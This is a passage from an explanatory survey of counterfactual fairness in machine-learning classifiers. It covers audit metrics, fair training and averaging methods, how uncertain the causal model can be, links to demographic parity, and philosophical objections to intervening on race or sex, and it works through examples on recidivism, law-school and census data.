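The positive switch rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive, here 18 out of 120, or 15%. The negative switch rate is the share of positive predictions that become negative, here 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. The overall switch rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses the overall rate under the name counterfactual disparity. The overall rate would still be 10% if ten women switched each way, although the classifier would then favour neither sex on balance. So an auditor should report both the positive and negative switch rates separately for each group.

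Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on court records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and then audited them. Race was not an input. The rates below are averages over many causal graphs that fit the data. In every graph, race, age and sex have no causes.

| Classifier | White defendants: "will not reoffend" becomes "will reoffend" | Black defendants: "will reoffend" becomes "will not reoffend" |
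|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27% | 39% |
| Gradient boosting | 29% | 28% |
| Random forest | 42% | 37% |

All of these switches came through other features, such as prior convictions. The rates are large and in the direction that critics of such tools would expect. They also depend on the assumptions that linear equations describe how race influences criminal records and that there are no hidden common causes.

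Switch rates can miss large changes in the underlying score. With a threshold of 50%, someone whose score falls from 90% to 55% keeps the same label, while a fall from 51% to 49% counts as a switch. Pinto and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the root mean squared difference between the original and counterfactual scores. Switch rates can also be positive for a classifier that meets the definition but has a random element. The coin-tossing lender is an example, because the coin can change the label even when nothing about the applicant changes.

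The same formulas work with any method of generating counterfactuals, but what the rates mean depends on the method. Pinto and colleagues generate counterfactuals without a causal model, by moving each feature to the same percentile in the other group, among people with the same true label. For example, a woman with high testosterone for a woman becomes a man with high testosterone for a man. This treats nearly every difference between the groups as a consequence of the attribute. In the religion version of the insurance example, this method would change a driver's taste in cars along with the driver's religion, even though religion does not affect taste in cars there.

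### Penalising differences between counterfactual pairs

Once a developer can generate counterfactuals, an obvious way to train a fairer predictor is to penalise any difference between the two predictions. For a predictor f and a person with counterfactual features x′, the training loss becomes

loss(f(x, a), y) + λ(f(x, a) − f(x′, a′))²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Models of many kinds can use it, and a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up.

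A penalty discourages unfairness but does not rule it out. In the example of the university that predicts graduates' success, X = A + U and Y = U + 0.5A, and the groups are equally large. Without a penalty, the most accurate predictor changes by 0.5 when A changes. With squared error and λ = 1, the change falls to 0.1, and with λ = 10 it falls to about 0.012. No finite λ brings it to zero, because allowing a small enough difference always reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, make the general point that methods of this kind do not guarantee perfect fairness.

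Penalties are still useful when the causal graph is uncertain. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort features into definite descendants of the protected attribute, definite non-descendants and possible descendants. They calculate how unfair a trained model could be given the remaining uncertainty about the graph, then adjust the model with a penalty on the worst case. An earlier approach dropped every possible descendant, which can leave very little to predict from.

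### Combining the two predictions

Zuo and colleagues' method uses all the features and still guarantees counterfactual fairness. They combine a person's actual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, which gives the same result in either order, such as the average. They then train an ordinary model on the result and the background variables. The counterfactual version of the person produces the same two sets of features in the opposite order, so the model receives identical inputs and must make the same prediction. The guarantee holds whatever the model learns, provided the counterfactuals are correct.

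Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average the predictions instead of the features. Let f* be the most accurate predictor without any fairness constraint. For an attribute with two values, their fair predictor is

f_fair(x, a) = P(A = a) f*(x, a) + P(A = a′) f*(x′, a′)

so each world's prediction counts in proportion to the size of the group. At the university, a graduate with A = 1 and X = 1.5 has an unconstrained prediction of 1 in the actual world and 0.5 in the counterfactual one. With equal groups, the fair prediction is 0.75 in both.

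Zhou and colleagues prove that if U is independent of A and can be recovered exactly from x and a, no perfectly fair predictor is more accurate than this one. Under these assumptions, a fair predictor must make the same prediction for everyone with the same U. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average outcome of those people. Since U is independent of A, the two groups appear among them in the same proportions as in the whole population, and these proportions are the weights in the formula.

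A developer can apply this average to a finished classifier without retraining it. If the counterfactuals are correct, the averaged output is perfectly fair even when the classifier is poor. If the counterfactual features are wrong by at most ε, and the classifier's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the remaining average effect of A is at most Lε.

In theory, averaging and a Level 3 predictor trained on the true U converge on the same answer with unlimited data, but averaging can do better when data is limited. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) found in *FairPFN* that averaging had lower error on simulated data where they knew the true background variables. They suggest this happens because the observed features already contain information about the causal equations, which a model trained only on background variables has to learn from scratch.

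### The accuracy cost of perfect fairness

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy perfect counterfactual fairness must cost. For squared error, the minimum increase is

Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

Requiring counterfactual fairness increases the expected loss by an amount that depends on how much the outcome differs between groups among people with the same background variables U. At the university, this difference is always 0.5 and the variance of A is 0.25, so the increase is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. In the race version of the insurance example, race makes no difference to accidents once U is known, so the loss does not increase. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, the increase is the mutual information between A and Y given U, which measures how much A still reveals about the outcome once U is known.

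A method can lose more than this minimum. Fair K, for instance, discards everything in a student's GPA and LSAT score that K does not capture. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of that information. It assumes that the features depend partly on a latent ability and partly on chance, and it redraws the chance part in the counterfactual world. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among people of equal ability.

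Their method ranks each student by predicted grade among students of the same group and ability. It then finds the predicted grade at that rank in every group and gives the student the average of these grades, weighted by group size. Like Zhou and colleagues' average, it works on a predictor that has already been trained.

One of their simulations shows both kinds of loss. Ability V is uniform between 0 and 1. A feature X equals V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other, and the outcome is almost exactly X. Zhou and colleagues' formula implies that a perfectly fair predictor must have an RMSE at least about 100 times that of the unconstrained predictor, whose predictions are nearly perfect. The new method's RMSE was 101 times as high. Fair K's was 111 times as high because it also discarded the noise in X, which helps predict the outcome and is unrelated to the group. A method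 that only equalised the overall distributions of predictions had a lower RMSE, 85 times as high, but it was not counterfactually fair because it matched the most able people in one group with the least able in the other.

The following results are relative to an unconstrained predictor and use the latent-knowledge model on the law school data, with only Black and white students included.

| Method | RMSE | Counterfactual unfairness |
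|---|---|---|
| Fair K | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
| Equal overall distributions | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| Matching ranks at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.009 |

Matching ranks removed 99% of the measured unfairness and raised the error by 5%, compared with 9% for Fair K. But the method and the measurement use the same estimate of ability. When Generali Lince and colleagues estimated ability with a neural network instead, their method removed only 80% of the unfairness and raised the error by 0.2%. If the estimate of ability still contains the effects of race, matching on it leaves those effects in place.

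A developer can also get partial fairness by mixing the fair and unconstrained predictions. An equal mix keeps a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full fairness would add. Learning to be perfectly fair takes a lot of data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the remaining unfairness takes about eight times as much data, and there is a proof that no method can learn the best fair predictor at a faster rate.

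All these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect discrimination. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) argues that a counterfactually fair predictor can be the most accurate one for a population without the bias. The university example supports a modest version of this claim. Let A = 1 for men, and suppose employers stop discriminating, so that Y = U + 0.5 for everyone. The old unconstrained predictor is right about men and 0.5 too low for women, so its average squared error is 0.125. The fair predictor is 0.25 too low for everyone, so its average squared error is 0.0625, and it now ranks people correctly. The argument doesn't apply to the coach choosing runners, who would still lose accuracy in a fair world because the attribute would still affect the outcome.

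### Auxiliary variables and models that need no causal graph

Some recent methods try to reduce the loss of accuracy by changing the graph. In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from a version of the Fair K graph with an arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome. They remove that arrow and add a latent auxiliary variable that influences both. Because this variable is not a descendant of the protected attribute, a predictor can use it under Lemma 1. To control the balance between fairness and accuracy, they add a second latent variable and penalise its distance from the first during training. A heavier penalty favours fairness. They report better counterfactual fairness than earlier methods on simulated and real data.

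The new graph reopens the loophole that Kusner and colleagues closed with the example of the mother's race. A variable that causes the protected attribute may carry most of the same information, and the graph allows an auxiliary variable that is almost a copy of the attribute. A predictor could then meet the definition because of how someone drew an arrow in the graph, while treating people much as before. Anyone who uses the method should be able to say what the auxiliary variable represents and why it is acceptable for a decision to depend on it.

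Other researchers try to do without a causal graph supplied by the user. In simulations, *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) found that using a wrong causal model increased one measure of the gap between counterfactual predictions from 2.9 to 3.8. Its own method, which learns from the data without being given a causal model, kept the gap below 2.9. But when Robertson and colleagues tried a pre-trained version of that method on American census data, they saw little improvement over a standard method for equalising group outcomes.

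Their own system, FairPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on about 1.5 million simulated causal models. For each one, they generated biased data and a fair version of the outcome, made by removing every causal arrow leading from the protected attribute. The network learned to predict the fair outcome from the biased data. It can make predictions on a new dataset without further training, as long as the protected attribute's column is marked. On the law school and census data, it reduced the average effect of the attribute to below 0.01, with accuracy close to that of an unconstrained model. The predicted probability for any individual changed by less than 0.05 in the law school data and less than 0.2 in the census data.

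These results are the most promising so far for people who have no causal graph, but Robertson and colleagues still had to assume a graph for each dataset to measure them. Observational data fit many causal models, and FairPFN in effect favours those that resemble the simulations it was trained on. It handles one protected attribute with two values and assumes nothing in the data causes that attribute. When Robertson and colleagues broke this assumption in a simulation, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. On the law school data, removing the influence of race also made its predictions more strongly correlated with sex.

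## Checking the causal model behind a counterfactual test

Every counterfactual test needs a causal model, whether a user specifies it or a system such as FairPFN learns to act as if it had one. If the model is wrong, the auditor compares real people with the wrong counterfactual versions of them, and the test can make an unfair classifier look fair or a fair one look unfair. Some of these errors can be detected from data, but others would stay hidden even with unlimited data and perfect experiments.

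### Two models that no experiment can separate

Suppose an employer shortlists everyone who holds a certain professional certificate, and half the people in each of two groups hold it. Let X be 1 for people with the certificate and 0 for everyone else, so the employer's prediction is X. Two causal models could explain the data.

- **Aptitude model:** half of all people have an aptitude for the exam (U = 1), and they get the certificate whichever group they belong to. So X = U.
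- **Timetable model:** half of all people are free only in the evenings (U = 1) and half only in the mornings (U = 0). Classes run in the evenings where group 1 lives and in the mornings where group 0 lives, and everyone who can attend gets the certificate. So X = U if A = 1, and X = 1 − U if A = 0.

| | Aptitude model | Timetable model |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders in each group | 50% | 50% |
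| Certificate holders under do(A = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Certificate holders under do(A = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| People whose shortlisting depends on their group | 0% | 100% |

Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would give the same results under both models. Yet changing a person's group would reverse the employer's decision for everyone in the timetable model and for no one in the aptitude model, where the employer is counterfactually fair. If some people fit one model and some the other, the true share of decisions that would be reversed could be anywhere between none and all. Recording when people are free would help, because under the timetable model it would predict who has the certificate. But some influences always go unrecorded, and the same question arises about those.

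Silva (2024), a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, makes the same point with continuous features in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. For the car insurer, his argument is that the equation X = A + U implicitly assumes a driver has the same U in both worlds. Suppose instead that a driver has one background value for each world, both standard normal, with correlation ρ. The results of any observation or experiment would be the same whatever the value of ρ. For the driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5, the predictor X − A gives 0.5 in the actual world. In the counterfactual world, its value is normally distributed with mean 0.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². It stays at 0.5 if ρ = 1, becomes −0.5 if ρ = −1, and is unrelated to the actual prediction if ρ = 0.

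Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2017 and described such assumptions as provisional conjectures. The statistician Philip Dawid goes further and calls them metaphysical, though according to Silva he accepts that counterfactual models have some uses.

### Requiring fairness under several models

In the certificate example, demanding fairness under every plausible model would allow only a constant score, which is useless for prediction. Under the aptitude model, a person with the certificate must get the same score in either group. Under the timetable model, a person with the certificate in one group must get the same score as a person without it in the other.

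Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva therefore settled for approximate fairness in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, write the requirement as

P(|Ŷ(a) − Ŷ(a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

so a person's prediction may change by more than ε with probability at most δ. The developer writes down several causal models and penalises violations under all of them during training. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the employer could score certificate holders at most 0.1 higher than other people. The method protects only against the models on the developer's list, and a developer who never thought of the timetable model would get no warning of it.

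### Bounds and hidden common causes

Instead of listing models, an auditor can calculate the range of answers that the data allow. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) defines the bounds on a counterfactual probability as its minimum and maximum over all models that reproduce the observed distribution and satisfy the stated assumptions. If A shares no causes with X, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of each group with the certificate, the share of people whose shortlisting depends on their group is

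- at least |p₁ − p₀|
- at most the smaller of p₁ + p₀ and 2 − p₁ − p₀.

When both shares are 50%, the range is 0 to 100%, which is useless. When the shares are 90% and 80%, the range is 10% to 30%. If the auditor also assumes that nobody would lose the certificate by belonging to group 1, the answer is exactly 10%, but the extra precision comes entirely from that assumption. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) computes bounds for discrete data without a fully specified graph, and predicts that the bounds will widen as more candidate graphs are allowed.

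Knowing only the direction of a causal effect can sometimes be enough to rank two people, even when their exact counterfactuals are unknown. Silva considers two law school applicants with the same grades, one of whom has a disability that makes studying harder. If the disability never raises anyone's grades, the disabled applicant's grades would be the same or higher without it, and the other applicant's would be the same or lower with it. The disabled applicant therefore does at least as well as the other in both conditions, so any fair score that rises with the grades in each condition must rank the disabled applicant at least as high.

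Because bounds are often wide, *Beyond Bounds* (Kim, Cho and Lee, 2026) calculates the probability that a classifier is counterfactually fair, given a prior distribution over the causal models that fit the data. The result depends heavily on that prior. In the 50% example, a uniform prior on the share of affected people gives a 10% chance that the share is below 10%, while someone who thinks the timetable model is far-fetched would put that chance much higher. More data of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because all the remaining models fit it equally well.

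Hidden common causes of the protected attribute and the features add a separate uncertainty. Kilbertus, Ball and others proposed a sensitivity analysis for them in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). According to Valério and colleagues, the method keeps the graph fixed, varies the covariance of the unobserved influences, and bounds the unfairness that could result.

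A simpler version works for the car insurer. The groups differ by 1 in their average taste for red cars. Suppose hidden common causes, such as the town in the religion version, account for a share c of that gap. Changing a driver's protected attribute then changes X by 1 − c, so the prediction X − A changes by c and the prediction 0.8(X − 0.5) changes by 0.8(1 − c). The two changes are equal when c is about 0.44, so an auditor who prefers X − A is right as long as common causes account for less than 44% of the gap. Reporting this threshold is much more useful than only stating that the model assumes no hidden common causes, because people who know the towns and the dealers can argue about whether 44% is plausible.

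### Averaging over uncertain graphs

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, too many to check by hand. Valério and colleagues used an algorithm to search for graphs that fit the data.

1. The auditor states some restrictions, for example that no other feature causes race.
2. The algorithm searches for a graph on each of many random resamples of the data. Where the data leave an arrow's direction open, the auditor keeps every version.
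3. The auditor fits equations to each graph, generates counterfactuals from it and calculates the switch rates.
4. The spread of the switch rates shows how much the verdict depends on the graph.

The first test used 1,000 simulated people, each with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The results below are for logistic regression. The positive switch rate is the share of people with A = 0 and a negative prediction whose prediction would become positive if A were 1.

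| Restriction on the search | Candidate graphs | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 109 | 57.9% | 50–66.7% |
| No arrow from the attribute to X₁ | 209 | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| No arrow from the attribute to X₂ | 100 | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

The unrestricted search gave a rate of 20.5%. Forbidding one arrow, from the attribute to X₁, lowered the rate to 0.4% and made the interval much narrower. Putting the attribute before both features in the causal order also narrowed the interval, but raised the rate to 57.9%. The interval measures only how much the rate varies across the candidate graphs, and that variation can be small because all the graphs share the same mistaken restriction. An auditor should therefore report the results under several sets of restrictions, as this table does.

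The same caution applies to their audit of reoffending predictions in Florida, whose average switch rates appear in the previous section. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, the share whose prediction would change if they were Black ranged across 352 graphs from 24.5% to 29.1% for logistic regression and from 41.7% to 42.3% for the random forest. For gradient boosting, both ends of the range were 28.8%. The choice among these graphs makes little difference. But every graph used linear equations and assumed no hidden common causes, so the ranges don't include any error from those assumptions.

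Valério and colleagues audited classifiers that predicted income from American census data, with gender as the protected attribute. Searching causal graphs without restrictions suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. After they ruled out graphs in which variables such as occupation cause age or sex, the audit found unfairness towards women with high confidence. Those restrictions are hard to dispute, so this is a good use of the method.

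### Training against the worst case

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, set out what an auditor must assume for more data to lead to the correct counterfactuals. The auditor must know which features the attribute influences, no hidden common cause may link those features to the attribute once the other features are known, and both groups must occur among people with the same other features. Each influenced feature must also be a smooth function of one background variable, and must either always rise or always fall as that variable increases.

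For a single continuous feature, they prove that these assumptions leave only two possible counterfactuals. A person at percentile p of one group moves to either percentile p or percentile 100 − p of the other. The driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 is at the 69th percentile of group 1, so the counterfactual X is either 0.5, the 69th percentile of group 0, or −0.5, the 31st. These are the cases ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Assuming a single background variable rules out all values of ρ in between.

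Their method trains two neural networks, a generator that produces the counterfactual features and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish these from real features. With enough data the generator should converge on one of the two answers, but which one depends on how training starts. Ma and colleagues therefore train ten generators and penalise the classifier for the largest difference any of them produces between actual and counterfactual predictions.

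The researchers tested the method on 101,570 simulated law school records, where they knew the true counterfactuals. It scored up to about 30% higher than earlier methods on a measure that subtracts a multiple of unfairness from accuracy. They also compared its predictions for real defendants with those of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

| | COMPAS | Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
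| Accuracy | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| False positive rate for Black defendants | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| False negative rate | 26.9% | 30.3% |

These experiments give the worst-case guarantee only limited support. The proof covers one continuous feature, but the law school data have two influenced features and the court data include counts of past offences. With several features there is a continuum of possible counterfactuals, and ten generators may all produce similar ones. The simulated test scores also contain little random variation, which is when the possible counterfactuals lie closest together. The COMPAS comparison measures error rates, since nobody knows the real defendants' counterfactuals.

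The classifier also never receives the protected attribute. In the insurance example, that restriction would rule out X − A and leave a constant as the only fair predictor.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are basically equivalent. If so, auditors could compare positive prediction rates across groups instead of checking a causal model.

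Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity is sound if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a gives

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a)

The left side is the actual rate in group a, and the right side is the rate the same people would have in group a′. If the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, the right side equals the actual rate in group a′, so the two groups have equal rates. If the distributions differ, the rates can differ too. In the religion version of the insurance example, the prediction from taste in cars alone is counterfactually fair, but it averages 0.8 higher in one group because of where people live.

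The proof of the converse takes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treats its output as the estimate of the latent variable. A new predictor then outputs the same number, which does not change when A changes, so it counts as counterfactually fair. Silva objects that calling a number a latent variable does not make it one, and does not show what would happen to a person whose attribute changed. In the certificate example, the employer's prediction satisfies demographic parity exactly, but under the timetable model, changing A would change the prediction for everyone.

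Rosenblatt and Witter say that they consider a setting where they may build a causal model of their choice, and their claim can be defended in that setting. If A shares no causes with the features, a predictor that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under at least one model that fits the data, just as the employer is under the aptitude model. But an auditor needs to know whether the predictor is fair under the true model, and Silva is right about that question. The bounds above show that, for a yes-or-no prediction with no common causes, the gap in positive rates is the smallest possible share of people whose prediction depends on their group. A large gap therefore proves that the predictor is unfair, but it can also be unfair when the gap is zero.

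Demographic parity can also expose a bad causal model, such as the additive-error model behind Fair Add. Rosenblatt and Witter tested whether the model's residuals were independent of race and sex by comparing their ranks across four groups. The LSAT residuals differed between the groups, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the resulting predictions also failed demographic parity. So the additive-error model is wrong, at least as they fitted it. The latent-knowledge model passed with a p-value of 0.95, which is reassuring but does not show that its individual counterfactuals are right.

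*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, by Jacy Reese Anthis and Victor Veitch, shows that the group fairness criterion that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data arose. The table gives their three cases and the gaps they measured for a counterfactually fair predictor on census data with a simulated attribute and simulated biases. They call predictive parity "calibration".

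| How the bias arose | Example | Matching criterion | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how the label is recorded | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| The attribute and the label affect who is in the data | Sick people and wealthier people get more lab tests | Equalized odds | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
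| The attribute and the features affect who is in the data | A bank has data only on its own customers | Predictive parity | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each case the predictor nearly satisfies the matching criterion and fails the other two, so an auditor who picked the wrong criterion would judge a fair classifier unfair.

These equivalences need strong assumptions. The protected attribute must share no causes with the other variables. Within each group, only the part of the features that the attribute does not influence may carry information about the label. The most important assumption is faithfulness, which means that no effects happen to cancel. It rules out the timetable model, where changing everyone's group would give half of them the certificate and take it from the other half. It also rules out X − A, which is fair only because effects cancel.

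Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for group fairness to achieve counterfactual fairness, but faithfulness is least plausible when those tools are used. Training a classifier for demographic parity teaches it to cancel differences between groups, so parity is better evidence of counterfactual fairness in a classifier that wasn't trained for parity.

Generali Lince and colleagues use demographic parity among people of equal ability as their criterion. They change the definition so that chance influences are redrawn in the counterfactual world, which means they don't need to know ρ, or how one person's luck in the two worlds is related. Tests of face classifiers show that counterfactual and group fairness can differ in practice.

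### The objection that everyone could do better

Even with a correct causal model, counterfactual fairness may be a bad rule for making decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel argue that policies meeting causal fairness constraints are almost always Pareto dominated. In university admissions, this means that everyone who values academic preparation and is neutral or favourable towards diversity would prefer a single alternative policy.

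Take two applicants from the same group who are competing for one place, and suppose the groups are equally large.

| Applicant | Chance of graduating | Chance if in the other group | Fair score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Q | 75% | 95% | 85% |

The fair score ranks Q above P. But admitting P instead would give a higher expected number of graduates and the same diversity, so anyone who cares only about these would prefer P. The conflict arises because group membership affects P and Q differently. If membership lowered everyone's chances by the same amount, the fair score would keep the order within each group, and the objection would be much weaker.

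Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that one prominent causal definition of fairness would require a university to admit everyone with the same probability. The insurer faces a similar problem when ρ is strictly between −1 and 1, because a driver's actual features don't fully determine the counterfactual ones. In that case, a formula based on X and A is exactly fair only if it gives everyone the same prediction.

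Silva, without naming that paper, says that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness alone to deliver Pareto optimality has misunderstood it. He says it determines what information a prediction may use, and the decision-maker can add other goals afterwards. For example, a lender could use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and the fair score to rank the rest. He adds that institutions could share the burden when a disadvantaged applicant fails, through public funds or easier transfers between university courses. Anthis and Veitch's argument about accuracy in an unbiased population, discussed in the previous section, is also relevant because Q might be the better choice if the university treated both groups equally.

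These replies give reasons to care about more than graduation numbers and diversity, but they don't refute the theorem. If Q's lower chance of graduating is real and the university cannot change it, choosing Q lowers the expected number of graduates, and the university should be able to say why it accepts that.

### A check for reviewers

For each assumption behind a counterfactual test, a reviewer can ask whether anyone tested it and what happens to the test's result if the assumption changes.

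| Assumption | Can data test it? | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Which features the attribute influences | Partly: data rule out some graphs | Add, remove or reverse the doubtful arrows |
| No hidden common causes | Partly, and mainly by measuring more variables | Find how strong a common cause would have to be to reverse the verdict |
| The form of the equations | Yes, for how the features are distributed in each group | Refit with more flexible equations, and check that the leftover terms are independent of the attribute |
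| How a person's features in the two worlds are related | No, not even with experiments | Repeat the test with the same percentile, the mirror-image percentile and an independent draw |

Changes to the causal model should be ones that an expert in the subject would take seriously, because few verdicts would hold under every model that fits the data. The timetable model should count only if there is some reason to think an influence works in opposite directions in the two groups.

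The Florida audit by Valério and colleagues does well on the first row because its verdict held across 352 graphs. Its linear equations could be tested on the same court records, and they are a poor fit for counts of past offences. For hidden common causes, a reviewer could ask how much of the racial gap in prior convictions would have to come from something like neighbourhood, rather than from race itself, for the switch rates to become small. The audit also assumes that each defendant's leftover terms are the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Court records cannot confirm that assumption, so the reviewer should ask to see the switch rates under at least one alternative.

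## Whether race or sex can be intervened on

Every test described so far sets a variable such as race or sex to a different value. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars object that this step has no definite meaning. "Had this applicant been of another race" could describe someone with a different name on the form, a different skin colour, different parents or a different life from birth, and a classifier might respond differently to each. Unless the tester specifies which change is meant, the result can't be attributed to any particular one.

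### Causes and manipulation

The objection began with statisticians who define causes through experiments. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin summarized it in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the manipulation has to be one that an experimenter could specify and carry out. A researcher can give a drug to some patients and withhold it from others, but cannot assign people a race.

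Pearl and others reply that an experiment can be impossible and still have a clear meaning. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would involve. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, uses this example to argue that the real problem is whether race can vary while a person's other properties stay the same, not whether the experiment is feasible. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could distinguish a decision that race caused from one that race merely predicts.

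Often the problem is that there are too many possible interventions. Weinberger discusses a thought experiment in which scientists edit a fetus's genes so that the child will belong to another race. Even if that made sense, it would be the wrong experiment for a job applicant whom an employer rejected last week, because she would have lived a different life and probably never have applied.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they put race into a regression. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) offer a modest interpretation of the result. Suppose Black patients' average blood pressure is 6 points higher than white patients', and 4 points higher after the regression adjusts for family income in childhood. If the adjustment is adequate, the 4 points estimate the gap that would remain if both groups had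 the same distribution of childhood incomes. Adjusting for adult income as well estimates a different quantity. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to commentators, they say they wanted a causal interpretation that did not require imagining a change to race itself.

A stronger reading treats the effect of race as the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. It assumes that someone could change all of these, at least hypothetically. The modest reading avoids that assumption, but it describes a gap between groups, so it cannot be used to determine whether the bank would have lent to a particular woman had she been white.

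### Features that are part of race or sex

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong, not just hard to apply. She argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so detecting discrimination requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

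Intervening on one variable in a causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each causal mechanism can change without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race violate this assumption, because some features that a graph shows as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

Their main comparison is with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and to attending Sunday Mass. To find the direct effect of being Catholic, an auditor would hold both fixed. This is easy to imagine for one person, since plenty of Catholics skip Mass. But the graph also implies that every Catholic could swap Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its present meaning and all its other effects. That is implausible, because the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Similarly, removing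 a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not show how water behaves without that atom, because what remains is not water.

In the Berkeley admissions case, the direct effect of gender is measured by holding department choice fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that mathematics being "a male-y thing" is part of what sex means in that society. Without such associations, sex would be only a bodily trait, like having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being unfair, but not in the way discrimination law addresses. If society started steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, that steering would make the trait worth protecting. So an analysis that sets department choice aside to isolate discrimination removes part of what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

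This is a strong argument against treating the direct effect as the natural measure of discrimination. It is a weaker objection to counterfactual fairness, which already changes every feature that the attribute influences. A counterfactual fairness test would change department choice whether it is part of gender or an effect of it, although the tester would still need to know how much to change it.

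The argument also depends on how many people the counterfactual changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can alter a feature for an individual, but object to drawing general conclusions about the category from doing so. A tester who edits one application doesn't change society or the classifier trained on its records. A counterfactual in which equal numbers of men and women apply to study mathematics is much harder to interpret, because sex might mean something different in that society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that such a counterfactual need not show whether Berkeley discriminated in the actual society.

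Even for a single application, the tester must decide which entries to edit. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example, which Weinberger discusses, of a man and a woman who wear the same dress to a job interview. Only the woman is dressed as employers expect. Editing a face in a photograph raises the same problem with hair and makeup.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court split over a choice of this kind. An employer had fired a gay man because of his sexual orientation. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case.

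| Employee | Employer's decision |
|---|---|
| Man attracted to men (the actual employee) | Fired |
| Woman attracted to men | Kept |
| Woman attracted to women | Fired |

The majority compared him with the woman attracted to men and found sex discrimination, while the dissenters compared him with the woman attracted to women and found none. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, and the two sides could agree on every entry in the table, so more data about the employer would not have settled which comparison was right.

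### Which theory of race the counterfactual needs

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what we have to believe about race before we can suppose that someone's race were different. They imagine Nora, a Latina loan applicant who is told she would have received the loan had she not been Latina. They consider three views.

- **Biological essentialists** think a race is a group with shared inherited traits. A tester could imagine changing those traits, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider the view scientifically outdated.
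- **Sceptics** think races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
- **Social constructivists** think history and power created racial categories, and that the concept is worth keeping in order to fight injustice.

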